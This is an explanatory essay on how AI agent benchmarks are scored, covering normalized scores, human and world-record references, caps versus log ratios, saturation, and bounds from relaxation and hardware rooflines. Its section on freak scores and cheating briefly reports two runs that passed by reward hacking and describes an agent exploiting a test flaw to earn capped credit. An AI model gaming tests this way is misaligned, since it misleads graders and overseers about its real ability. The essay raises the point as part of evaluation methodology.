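In the 2010s, researchers tested agents on about 60 Atari 2600 video games. They used the same normalized score, in which a player who presses buttons at random scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 1, or 100%. Papers still use those reference values, for instance *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

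The scale is uneven across games. In Pong, the random player loses by 20.7 points on average and the tester wins by 14.6. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so a perfect agent wins by 21 and scores (21 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 1.18. In Breakout, the random player gets 1.7 points and the tester 30.5, so an agent with 300 points scores 10.4. That Breakout result adds about nine times as much to an average as perfect play in Pong.

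Agents quickly overtook people by this measure. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes how claims grew from "human-level control" in many games to superhuman performance, once an agent had beaten the human baseline in all 57 games of the usual set. The review calls the superhuman claim misleading because the baseline is far below the best human play.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, had already placed the human world records for 58 games on the tester's scale. The median record was about 4,400%, so in a typical game the record holder was 44 times as far above random play as the tester was. Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, had a median score of about 200% against the tester and 4.2% against the records. It beat the record in two games.

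These figures are consistent, because replacing the reference divides every agent's score on a game by the same number, and 200% divided by 44 is about 4.5%. (Medians taken over different games needn't divide exactly.) The replacement can't change the order of the agents within a single game, but using the record made Rainbow appear further from the best human players and showed that a benchmark that had seemed finished still had plenty of room for improvement.

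A world record is the best result anyone ever submitted, which makes it an extreme case of the best of many attempts. Record holders had also played for hours, while researchers usually stopped the agents after 30 minutes. In games where an agent never dies, its score grows with the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore retested Rainbow under stricter rules, with and without the 30-minute limit. Removing the limit raised its median score only from 2.61% to 2.83% of the record, so playing time explains little of the gap.

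Later work, such as *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022), replaces the tester's score in the same formula with the world record, which is a stronger reference. A score above 100% then means the agent beat the record.

### Large multiples from a weak start

The starting solution can make a score as misleading as the reference can. *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, asks agents to make a language model answer requests faster. Each agent gets a model, one H100 graphics processor and two hours to set up a server. The server must keep at least 95% of the original accuracy on a set of exam questions, and another AI agent inspects each run for cheating. The score is the speedup over a plain set-up in PyTorch, a general-purpose machine learning library, combined across four situations, such as long prompts or many requests at once.

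The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, achieved a speedup of 8.08 times. For comparison, the benchmark's developers measured vLLM, free software made for this job, with its default settings. They also ran SMAC, an automatic search that tries combinations of vLLM's settings, with the same two hours and no language model to guide it.

| | Speedup over all four situations | Speedup with many requests at once |
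|---|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| vLLM, default settings | 4.05 | 48.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.08 | 33.93 |
| vLLM, settings chosen by SMAC | 11.53 | 46.70 |

Default vLLM provides half of the agent's speedup. The agent's server is therefore twice as fast as default vLLM, which is still a real gain. With many requests at once, the agent achieves a 34-fold speedup but is still 30% slower than default vLLM. Every agent's average was below default vLLM in that situation.

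The normalized score shows how much the choice of start matters. With plain PyTorch as the start and SMAC's result as the reference, Sonnet 4.6 scores (8.08 − 1) / (11.53 − 1) = 0.67. With vLLM's default as the start, it scores (8.08 − 4.05) / (11.53 − 4.05) = 0.54. With PyTorch as the start and vLLM's default as the reference, it scores 2.32. A reader who is told only "eight times faster" cannot choose between these descriptions. The most informative start is usually whatever a competent person would have used without the agent.

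Failed runs strongly affect these scores. Of 180 runs, 63 left no working server or didn't pass the checks, and each of these counted as a speedup of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 passed in only 5 of 12 runs and had an overall speedup of 2.25. The developers then told it to change one thing at a time, keep a log and reserve the last 15 minutes for validation. With these instructions, it passed in 11 of 12 runs and its speedup rose to 8.61, higher than Sonnet 4.6's with the ordinary instructions.

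Opus 4.6 often found a good configuration and then lost it. Scoring the best valid server from each run, instead of the final one, would have doubled its result from 3.89 to 7.77. Counting failures makes sense for someone who needs a working server after two hours. But it makes the score a poor measure of how much the model knows about fast servers, because the agents mentioned most of the relevant techniques and seldom tested them properly. In the median run, the agent tried only one set of non-default vLLM settings.

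SMAC's result is also a useful reference. It takes two hours to produce on one processor, and a grader can produce a new one for every new model or machine. It can't show how an agent compares with a skilled person, but it does show whether the agent achieved more than a simple search would have.

### When agents have passed the reference

Kinniment and colleagues found that, by November 2026, public models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. Normalized scores of 1 or more have become common on these tasks.

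A human reference still works well on tasks that depend on judgment, because most results fall below it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's older time-horizon suite included RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering tasks, along with more general software tasks (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described the suite as already nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Because so few tasks remained unsolved, the 95% confidence interval for the model's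 time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

When this happens, an optimization task stays more informative than a pass-or-fail one because its score can keep rising. Agent Y's 1.50 on the sales program still means that Y saved 1.5 times as much time as an engineer did in eight hours of work. The score will mean the same in five years if the grader doesn't change the reference and keeps a record of how the engineer worked. The grader can also still tell Y and Z apart, since they score 1.50 and 1.60.

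The reference doesn't show how much longer the engineer would have needed to reach 25 seconds, or whether the engineer could have done it at all. A score above 1 also means different things on different tasks. A program that reached the 10-second bound would score 1.80 on Task A, while the highest possible score on Task B is 1.40. An agent that scored 1.40 on both tasks would have no room left to improve on Task B but would still be 20 seconds above the bound on Task A.

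A stronger human reference is expensive and may be hard to get. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks and skilled engineers cost $100 an hour. Five eight-hour attempts at each task cost $80,000 in total. Giving each engineer two working weeks instead raises the total to $800,000. Hiring 50 engineers per task for eight hours each also costs $800,000, but if scores are normally distributed, it raises the expected best result only from 1.2 standard deviations above the mean to 2.2. Enough people with the right skills may not be available, or may not be willing to spend two weeks on an exercise. Cotra notes that the human times for METR's longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

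Computing adds to the cost of scoring against human experts. OpenRSI, a project led by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and an Amazon laboratory, is building a benchmark from real AI training projects. A single run of its three sample tasks takes between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours, or roughly $12,000 to $42,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A human expert would need five times as much to test five ideas at full scale.

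OpenRSI gives the agent the best recipe the human developers had found and scores what the agent adds. This provides a strong reference without paying for new human attempts. But because the recipe is also the starting point, the normalized score would divide by zero, so the improvement has to be measured in some other unit.

A new reference also takes time to collect, and agents improve in the meantime. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months. If a grader needs four months to recruit experts, run their attempts and check the results, newer agents will have overtaken the ones that prompted the work by the time the reference is ready.

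## What to do with scores above the reference

A grader who can't get a stronger reference in time has to decide how to score a result that beats the old one. For example, Agent Y's sales program takes 25 seconds, and the engineer's, which is the reference, takes 50. The grader can record only a pass, give partial credit that stops at the engineer's result, or keep adding credit beyond it for every second saved or every halving of the time.

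If *s* is the normalized score, the options are:

| Method | Formula | What it assumes about gains beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 1 if *s* ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | They are worth nothing, and neither is progress that falls short of the reference |
| Cap | min(*s*, 1) | They are worth nothing |
| Linear | *s* | A second saved beyond the reference is worth as much as a second saved before it |
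| Log ratio | log(start / result) / log(start / reference) | Halving the time again is worth as much as halving it the first time |

On Task A, the log formula gives Y a score of log(100/25) / log(100/50) = 2, because Y halved the time twice and the engineer halved it once. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the score. For Task B, where more points are better, the formula becomes log(result / start) / log(reference / start).

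| | Pass mark, average | Cap, average | Linear, average | Log ratio, Task A | Log ratio, Task B | Log ratio, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.075 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Agent Y | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Agent Z | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 2.32 | 0.92 | 1.62 |

Agent Z comes last with a pass mark or a cap, ties for first on the linear score and wins on the log ratio. The cap removes all of Z's advantage on Task A but keeps its shortfall on Task B. The cap makes sense if the company wants to know whether an agent can stand in for the expert on both tasks, since a very fast sales program doesn't make up for a weak contest entry. If the company instead wants the agent that is best at speeding up programs, the cap makes no sense.

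### When a second halving is worth as much as the first

Suppose someone starts from the engineer's 50-second program and cuts it to 25 seconds. That person has halved the running time, just as the engineer did from 100 seconds. A log scale gives both steps the same credit, so the credit for a step doesn't depend on how much other people had already done.

The log ratio also gives the same score whether the company measures seconds or runs per hour. Y's linear score doubled when the company counted runs per hour, but its log ratio is 2 in both cases because the program is four times as fast by either measure. Z's average log ratio also stays above Y's wherever the engineer stopped between 100 seconds and the 10-second bound, whereas a 10-second change was enough to decide the winner on the linear score.

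A log scale gives equal credit for each halving of the run time. For a company that pays for computing by the second, that is too much credit for the later halvings. The first halving saves 50 seconds a night, the second 25 and the third 12.5, so a linear score in seconds matches the bill. For a company with one machine and a long queue of sales files, the log scale gives the later halvings too little credit, because the first halving adds 36 runs an hour and the second adds 72. If the run only has to finish within 30 seconds, a pass mark at 30 seconds is enough.

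A log ratio also needs a true zero. If fuel in the delivery plan costs $20,000 at the start, $10,000 in an expert's plan and $5,000 in an agent's, the agent scores 2 on fuel alone. Adding the $980,000 warehouse rent to all three figures lowers the score to 1.50, which is what the linear score gives with or without the rent. Percentages cause a similar problem. If a classifier starts at 80% accuracy, the expert reaches 90% and the agent 95%, the agent scores 1.46 when the grader takes logs of the accuracy and 2.00 with logs of the error rate. The zero for contest points is also a convention, so Z's 0.92 on Task B depends partly on where the organizers set that zero.

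### What a count of wins leaves out

Pass marks produce results that are easy to report, such as the number of tasks on which an agent beat the expert. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert on 86 of 100 scientific coding problems in *REE* (Research Entrance Exam), a benchmark with problems from active research in 23 domains (Xuan, 2026). An agent gets a working starter solution and up to 12 hours to improve it, and the benchmark scores the result against an established expert solution on a common scale. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol beat the expert on 81 problems. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026) reports 67 for GLM-5.3 and 61 for Grok 4.7.

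The count clearly separates Opus from Grok, but it can't show that Opus is better than Sol. Each model tried each problem once. Even if Opus won every problem that Sol won, the two would differ on only five problems. If each model were equally likely to win each of those five, the same model would win all of them one time in 16.

Opus already has 86 wins on the 100 problems, so even if a successor scored ten points higher on every problem, the count could rise by at most 14. The count also ignores margins. According to EconoTimes, Opus beat the expert by more than five points on 72 problems, which means it won 14 by five points or fewer, yet all 86 wins count the same. Xuan found that Opus and Sol both passed the expert solutions within the first two hours on average, so on a typical problem nothing they gained in the remaining ten hours could add a win.

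*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests 16 coding agents on 32 program-optimization tasks, has the same problem, with correctness as the pass mark. Every agent wrote a correct program on at least 26 tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra did so on all 32 but scored 37.9% for speed, while Kimi K3 did so on 28 and scored 42.5%. With single runs, a gap that small may not establish which agent ranks higher. The larger differences are more convincing. Two Claude agents at least doubled the speed on 22 or more tasks, while the other fourteen agents did so on 8 to 17. Those fourteen agents wrote 412 correct programs, of which 125 were less than 1.25 times as fast as the original.

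People can also beat reference solutions. When Kinniment, Lajko and colleagues introduced RE-Bench, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at its seven tasks. Seventeen attempts (about 24%) matched or beat what the researchers called strong reference solutions. Capping scores at the reference would have given all 17 the same score.

### Saturation in the measure instead of the tasks

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that when a benchmark stops separating the best agents, the fault often lies in the scoring. Developers usually conclude that the tasks have become too easy and write harder ones. Dong and colleagues re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks and grouped the agents into tiers. Going down the ranking, they started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader, using a test that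 keeps the chance of any false split at 5%.

Three of the benchmarks only record whether each task passed: SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (jobs on a command line) and OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer). The top ten agents form a single tier on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and two tiers on OSWorld-Verified. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified are within 3.6 percentage points of each other, whereas in September 2024 the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Each of the current top ten still fails at least a fifth of the tasks, so there is room for higher scores.

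On SWE-bench Verified, errors in the tests are larger than the score gaps between neighbouring agents. Stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing repairs. Correcting for this reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs with different scores. Deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8, so the order of neighbours was already mostly noise. Allowing scores above the reference wouldn't help here, because a repair either works or doesn't. Such benchmarks need better tests, more tasks or more attempts.

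The other five benchmarks release a measured quantity for each run, so Dong and colleagues could score the same runs with a pass mark, with a cap, and with a score that leaves room above the reference. The last of these runs from 0 to 3 and is a log ratio on most of these benchmarks. The table gives the number of tiers among the top ten agents, and more tiers mean a finer ranking. The number in brackets is a saturation index, which is near 1 when the gap between the first and fifth agents is within the noise and near 0 when the gap is clear.

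| Benchmark | Reference | Runs that beat it | Pass mark | Cap | Room above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Median human contestant | 47.8% | 1 (1.00) | 1 (0.93) | 3 (0.03) |
| SWE-fficiency (7 models) | Expert's speedup | 36.3% | 4 (0.10) | 5 (0.01) | 4 (0.02) |
| AlgoTune (speeding up numerical programs) | Reference solver | 70.6% | 2 (0.63) | 2 (0.88) | 3 (0.58) |
| METR's time-horizon tasks | Human participant | 3.7% | 3 (0.51) | 3 (0.55) | Not released |
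| MLE-bench | Gold medal | 10.8% | 4 (0.10) | 3 (0.52) | 3 (0.73) |

ALE-Bench is the clearest case in which capping scores at the reference discards the information that separates agents. Its own score, the average contest performance, separates the top ten agents into three tiers. With a pass mark at the median human, five models pass 39 of the 40 problems and all ten agents tie. Adding partial credit below the median human doesn't break the tie, but scoring only pass or fail below it and measuring the margin above it restores all three tiers.

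The other benchmarks support the argument less well. On AlgoTune, most runs beat the reference, yet giving credit above it adds only one tier and barely changes the saturation index. SWE-fficiency's pass mark already separated the models. On MLE-bench, credit above the reference made the ranking worse because a few extreme results on Kaggle's metrics added noise. Dong and colleagues conclude that margins help mainly where a pass mark no longer separates models. The table is consistent with that, but only ALE-Bench shows a large effect.

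### Why a higher pass mark only moves the problem

Instead of changing the score, a grader could make the pass mark stricter. With a mark of 50 seconds, X, Y and Z all pass Task A. With a mark of 22 seconds, only Z passes, and X and Y both get zero even though Y's program is twice as fast as X's. Once every agent reaches 15 seconds, the new mark can't distinguish between them either.

Dong and colleagues tested this remedy on ALE-Bench by comparing 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later. The entries again give tiers among the top ten, with the saturation index in brackets.

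| Score | Earlier models | Later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 (0.94) | 1 (1.00) | 9% |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 (1.00) | 2 (0.08) | 89% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 (0.41) | 1 (0.85) | 0% |
| Six pass marks per task | 2 (0.94) | 3 (0.15) | 0% |
| Cap | 2 (0.75) | 1 (0.93) | 0% |
| Linear | 1 (0.83) | 1 (0.82) | 0% |
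| Log ratio | 1 (0.70) | 3 (0.005) | 0% |
| Log ratio with a limit of 3 | 2 (0.68) | 3 (0.03) | 0% |

Any single pass mark works for only one range of ability. A mark set at the contest winner's score separates the best later models but gives nearly nine in ten earlier models a zero, while a mark that suits the earlier models gives the later ones the same score. Giving each task its own mark, set where half the earlier models pass, also ties the later top ten. Using several marks per task works better, and as the marks get closer together, the result approaches a continuous score.

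Using a higher reference did make the ranking of the newest models usable again for now, since an index of 0.08 is nearly as good as 0.03. That could be enough for a company that only wants to choose among this month's leading agents, but not for anyone who wants to follow progress over two years. Even among the later models, 73% scored zero against the contest winner. The experiment also keeps the tasks fixed, whereas a new version of a benchmark adds harder ones.

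Dong and colleagues had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 of the later models, which weakens the evidence. Among the 32 with verifiable dates, the limited log ratio still gives three tiers and the pass mark gives one, but the log ratio's saturation index rises to 0.41. With only 40 tasks, the difference between two tiers and three is also uncertain.

Replacing a benchmark makes it harder to compare new models with earlier ones, an effect the experiment doesn't measure. In 57 reports that seven AI companies published with their flagship models from 2024 to 2026, only about a third of the results on agent benchmarks were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship. For the rest, the company had usually changed the benchmark, its version, the subset of tasks or the software around the model. Some of those changes had other causes, such as test questions leaking into training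 data.

### Deriving the clipped log ratio

Dong and colleagues derive the log ratio from two requirements instead of choosing it for its results on ALE-Bench. Let *J* be the measured quantity, such as running time, and let *x* = *J* / *J*<sub>base</sub>, where *J*<sub>base</sub> is the value for a baseline, such as the starting solution.

1. The score must not depend on the unit, so that seconds and minutes give the same answer. It can then depend only on the ratio, as some function *f*(*x*).
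2. Credit must add up when improvements combine. If one change multiplies the quantity by *x* and another by *y*, then *f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*).

The only continuous functions that satisfy the second requirement are *f*(*x*) = *k* log *x*, for some constant *k*. Choosing *k* = 1 / log(*J*<sub>ref</sub> / *J*<sub>base</sub>) makes the reference score 1. With a floor, an upper limit (the "clip") and a check for validity, the full score is

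score = *G* × min(3, max(0, log(*J* / *J*<sub>base</sub>) / log(*J*<sub>ref</sub> / *J*<sub>base</sub>)))

where *G* is 1 for a valid result and 0 for an invalid one.

The derivation depends almost entirely on the second requirement, that credit add up. The linear score, which divides the share of running time saved, 1 − *x*, by the reference's share, also stays the same whether time is measured in seconds or minutes. It is ruled out because credit can add up only if every halving is worth the same. A company that pays for running time by the second has no reason to accept that. The derivation therefore supports its formula for graders who value equal ratios equally, but doesn't show that they should.

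The upper limit keeps tasks with weak references from dominating the average. On one SWE-fficiency task, the expert's version is only 1.001 times as fast as the original. An agent that doubled the speed would score log 2 / log 1.001, or about 693, on that task. Dong and colleagues calculate that without a limit, this task would make up a third of the total score. With the limit, no task can add more than 3/*n* to an average over *n* tasks.

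Dong and colleagues call the limit of 3 a convention. It hardly matters on ALE-Bench, where only 4% of runs reach it, but it can matter a lot when the reference is weak. If the engineer had stopped at 70 seconds, Y and Z would both hit the limit on Task A, and Y would lead with an average of 2.00 to Z's 1.96. Without the limit, Z would win easily. Dong and colleagues treat it as a sign that the grader should replace the reference when scores often hit the limit, and they leave out tasks whose reference barely improves on the baseline.

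They recommend the log ratio for running times and contest scores, and the linear score with the same limits for quantities without a natural zero, such as Kaggle's measures. The choice is doubtful for contest scores. The points on one ALE-Bench problem range over four orders of magnitude, and the top 5% of tasks supply 79% of the total on the linear score, compared with 11% on the log ratio, which is a good practical reason to take logs. But where the organizers have added a large constant to the points, the log ratio behaves like the linear score, as it did with the warehouse rent.

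The grader fixes the baseline and the reference and publishes both with a date. For running times, the grader keeps the baseline and reference programs and times them again on the machine that runs the agent's program. A later version of the benchmark can then use the same scale until there is a reason to change the baseline or the reference. Dong and colleagues tried this by dividing ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half. Re-running three agents was enough to link the halves, with an accuracy within 1 to 3 points of what they got by re-running every old model.

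### The numbers that Terminal-Bench throws away

Some pass-or-fail benchmarks already measure the quantity a grader would need. One Terminal-Bench 2.0 task asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The test times the query and compares the time with a threshold, but records only whether the agent passed. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks work like this. They found none in samples of 20 to 30 tasks from each of three other benchmarks, so the remedy applies only to a minority of agent tasks unless developers rewrite the rest to measure a quantity.

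They changed the tests of 13 such tasks to print the number and ran four models three times on each, for 156 runs at a cost of about $115. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed equally often, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed less often. The three tied models still differed widely on individual tasks. All their runs passed a task on speeding up a portfolio calculation, but Opus's median speedup was 10.9 times, while the other two reached 1.3 times, about the same as the reference solution. On a task about recovering a damaged model, the median error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60.

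The portfolio task also shows how much the upper limit can reduce a score. A speedup of 10.9 against a reference speedup of 1.3 has a log ratio of about 9, which the limit cuts to 3. On four of the 13 tasks, the limit applied so often that Dong and colleagues considered the reference too weak. Of all passing runs, 69% beat the reference solution.

These differences had little effect on the overall ranking. Comparing printed numbers separated four of the six pairs of models, and comparing passes separated three. The additional pair was Opus and Gemini, and the difference between them disappeared when the comparison left out failed runs. With three attempts per task, the experiment shows that a pass hides large differences on particular tasks, but it doesn't show that one of the tied models is better in general.

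The tied agents near the top of the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard also differ in cost. Their median number of tokens (pieces of text a model reads or writes) per run differs by up to 7.3 times. Dong and colleagues report cost separately from quality because a combined score on ALE-Bench mostly ranked the models by how cheap they were.

### Freak scores and cheating

The best argument for a cap is that it keeps one false result from ruining an average. In Budanaz and colleagues' test with fixed inputs, one program was recorded as 5,309 times as fast as the original but was really 20 times as fast. Suppose an expert had doubled the original's speed. Each method would then score the recorded and the real result as follows.

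| Method | Recorded result (5,309 times as fast) | Real result (20 times as fast) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 1 | 1 |
| Linear, measuring running time | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| Linear, measuring speed | 5,308 | 19 |
| Log ratio | 12.4 | 4.3 |
| Log ratio with a limit of 3 | 3 | 3 |

In a benchmark of 40 tasks, this one error would add 133 to the agent's average under the linear score on speed. The linear score on running time would barely change, because no program can save more than all of its running time. An uncapped score is therefore dangerous mainly when the quantity it measures has no upper limit. The limited log ratio gives the false result no advantage here, but still gives an agent more credit for a 20-fold speedup than for a twofold one.

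A cap reduces the damage from cheating but doesn't remove the reward for it. An agent whose honest program would score 0.4 still gains 0.6 by exploiting a flaw in the test, and the capped result looks like any other success. Extreme numbers make cheating easier to find. In the Terminal-Bench re-run, two of GPT-5.3-Codex's runs passed by reward hacking, and both stood out in the printed quantities. A grader who prefers capped scores should therefore also keep the raw results and investigate the extreme ones before applying the cap.

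Honest results can also distort an average. At the bound on Task A, the sales program, a linear score of 1.80 becomes a log ratio of 3.32, or 3 with the limit. At the bound on Task B, the contest, a linear score of 1.40 becomes a log ratio of 1.31. As agents approach both bounds, the sales program therefore counts for more than twice as much as the contest in an average of log ratios.

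## Measuring how much improvement is left

An agent that reaches the bound on both tasks has nothing left to gain, yet none of the uncapped scores so far gives it the same mark on each task. A grader can fix this by dividing the agent's gain by the room the expert left, instead of by what the expert achieved:

headroom closed = (result − reference) / (bound − reference)

The reference scores 0 and the bound scores 1 on every task. On Task A, the reference is the engineer's program, which takes 50 seconds, 40 more than the 10-second bound. Agent Y removed 25 of those 40 seconds, so it scores 25/40, or 0.625.

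| | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0 | 0.375 | 0.19 |
| Agent Y | 0.625 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Agent Z | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Y ranks first, although it tied with Z on the linear score. Z is 5 seconds ahead of Y on Task A and 50 points behind on Task B. When the unit is the expert's gain, 10 points count as much as one second, so the two differences cancel. When the unit is headroom, 5 points count as much as one second, so Z loses more on Task B than it gains on Task A.

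Operations research, the mathematical study of routes, schedules and similar decisions, uses a related measure that needs no human reference. When lower values are better, the *optimality gap* is usually (value − bound) / value, though some authors divide by the bound. Y's gap on Task A is (25 − 10) / 25, or 60%, so nobody can cut Y's running time by more than 60%. Unlike headroom closed, the gap depends on a true zero, so including a large fixed cost such as the warehouse rent makes it look smaller.

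### Finding a bound by relaxing the rules

Both measures need a bound, and a grader can often prove one without knowing the best solution. The usual method is *relaxation*, which means dropping some of the rules. Every solution that obeys all the rules also obeys the remaining ones, so the best solution to the relaxed problem is at least as good as the best real one. It helps to drop rules that make the problem hard to solve. For example, if the task is to plan a delivery tour with fixed stops, a grader can drop the rule that the route must be a loop and look only for the shortest network that connects every stop. A computer can find that network quickly, and no tour can be shorter than it.

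Suppose a bakery has 9 hours of oven time and 13 hours of a baker's time. A batch of bread earns $30 and takes 2 oven hours and 1 baker hour. A batch of cake earns $40 and takes 1 oven hour and 3 baker hours. An agent proposes three batches of each, which earn $210, and the grader wants to know how much more the bakery could earn.

If the bakery could make fractions of a batch, the problem would be a *linear program*, a type that computers solve routinely. The best plan would then be 2.8 batches of bread and 3.4 of cake, which would earn $220. That is an upper bound on what the bakery can earn from whole batches.

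A grader can check this bound without trusting the computer that found it, by putting a price on each resource. Suppose each hour of oven or baker time costs $10. A batch of bread uses three hours in total, which cost $30, and earns $30. A batch of cake uses four hours, which cost $40, and earns $40. So no plan can earn more than $10 for each hour it uses. The bakery has only 22 hours, so no plan can earn more than $220.

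Any prices that cover what each product earns give a valid bound. At $15 an hour the bound is $330, which is much less useful. Finding the prices with the lowest total is a second linear program, called the *dual*, and its answer always equals the best answer to the first one. Those prices are therefore a short proof that the relaxed problem has no better solution.

The agent's plan now has a gap of at most $10. To close it, a solver can split the problem into cases. With at most two batches of bread, the relaxed problem allows a profit of no more than about $207. With at least three, it allows no more than $210. Every plan falls into one of these cases, so the agent's $210 is optimal and no improvement is left. This method is called *branch and bound*. On large problems, the number of cases can grow too fast for the solver to finish, and it stops before closing the gap.

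### Hardware limits

For a program, the limit can come from the machine. A processor performs only so many arithmetic operations per second and moves only so many bytes per second to and from memory. The *roofline model* turns these two rates into a minimum running time:

minimum time = max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

It takes the larger of the two because a perfect program would calculate and move data at the same time, but would still have to wait for the slower activity.

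*SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the chip company NVIDIA that derives such limits from a program's source code. In the paper's worked example, two matrix multiplications need 83.9 million operations, which take at least 0.82 microseconds on an H100 graphics processor. A program that writes the first result to main memory and reads it back moves 2.03 megabytes, which takes 1.00 microsecond. A program that keeps the first result on the chip moves only 0.99 megabytes, so the arithmetic sets the limit at 0.82 microseconds. Only this lower figure can serve as a bound, since a valid program could take less than 1.00 microsecond.

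The simple formula can also set the minimum time too low. On-chip memory is small, so a program may have to fetch the same data repeatedly. Huang and colleagues found that accounting for these repeated fetches raises the minimum time by up to ten times.

Even a careful roofline applies to only one way of doing the calculation. Huang and colleagues reordered a chain of multiplications in one of DeepSeek's models, which cut the number of operations by a factor of 2.04 and so lowered the minimum time for the arithmetic. *Xe-Forge* (2026), a system for speeding up programs on Intel graphics processors, produced some programs that exceeded the calculated roofline because they needed less arithmetic. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) points out that lower-precision arithmetic, using 16 or 8 bits, can also beat an estimate made for 32-bit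 arithmetic, because the hardware handles shorter numbers faster. A roofline is therefore a true bound only if the task's rules fix the operations and the precision.

### What a score of 0.82 can hide

The most developed example of headroom scoring is SOL-ExecBench, which Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built on SOLAR's limits ("SOL" stands for speed of light). It has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. Each asks for a fast *kernel*, a program that runs one operation or a small group of them on a graphics processor, in this case NVIDIA's B200. The baseline is the fastest valid solution that a team of AI agents found using only PyTorch and standard Python packages. If *T*<sub>b</sub> is the baseline's time, *T*<sub>SOL</sub> the hardware limit and *T*<sub>k</sub> the new kernel's time, the score is

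*S* = (*T*<sub>b</sub> − *T*<sub>SOL</sub>) / ((*T*<sub>k</sub> − *T*<sub>SOL</sub>) + (*T*<sub>b</sub> − *T*<sub>SOL</sub>))

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, one at the limit scores 1, and a very slow one approaches 0. If *h* is the headroom closed, measured from the baseline, the formula simplifies to *S* = 1 / (2 − *h*). On Task A, X would score 0.50, Y 0.73 and Z 0.80. Because *S* never falls below 0, one terrible result can't ruin an average of *S* as it can an average of *h*. Closing the first tenth of the headroom adds 0.03 to the score, while closing the last tenth adds 0.09, so the formula also rewards the last steps more.

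To justify scoring against the limit, Lin and colleagues show that, across their workloads, speedup over the original PyTorch code was almost uncorrelated with the remaining distance from the limit (0.10, on log scales). A kernel could be ten times as fast as the original and still take more than ten times as long as the limit. They also report a correlation of 0.98 between *S* and headroom closed, but this is weaker support than it looks, because one is algebraically a function of the other whenever both start from the same baseline.

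Measuring headroom in seconds can also mislead when the starting program is slow. If a program takes 100 seconds, the bound is 1 second and an agent gets it down to 10, the agent has closed 91% of the headroom, but the program could still become ten times faster. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. Its system, built at Amazon around Claude Opus 5.5, led three of the benchmark's four public rankings on November 11, 2026. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures and are approximate because they combine averages over many problems.

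| Problems | Mean score *S* | Speedup over the baseline | Speedup at the hardware limit | Share of the limiting speed reached | Further speedup possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 0.823 | 4.04 | about 10 | 40% | 2.5 times |
| Combined operations | 0.819 | 3.62 | about 10 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| Low-precision operations | 0.910 | 9.19 | about 38 | 24% | 4.1 times |

The low-precision problems look closest to finished by mean score, even though they have the most room left for speed gains. On these problems, doubling the speed from 10 to 20 times the baseline adds less than 0.05 to *S*. Because *S* flattens out at high speedups, Qu and colleagues used the speedup as their agents' reward instead.

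Other developers report the share of the limiting speed, which is the shortest time the hardware allows divided by the measured time. *Warpline* (2026) reports shares of 14.5% to 18.1% for three agent set-ups on ten SOL-ExecBench problems. These figures look far worse than 0.82, partly because they are on a different scale. As with linear and log scores, the choice of scale depends on whether users value seconds saved or each further doubling of speed.

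### Known optima and estimated ones

When nobody can compute a problem's optimum, a grader can sometimes build a problem around a known optimum instead, which is called a *planted* optimum. For example, a grader cuts a 10 by 10 centimetre sheet into 30 rectangles, shuffles them and asks the agent to pack them into the smallest possible rectangle. The pieces have a total area of 100 square centimetres, so no packing can be smaller, and the original arrangement achieves that area.

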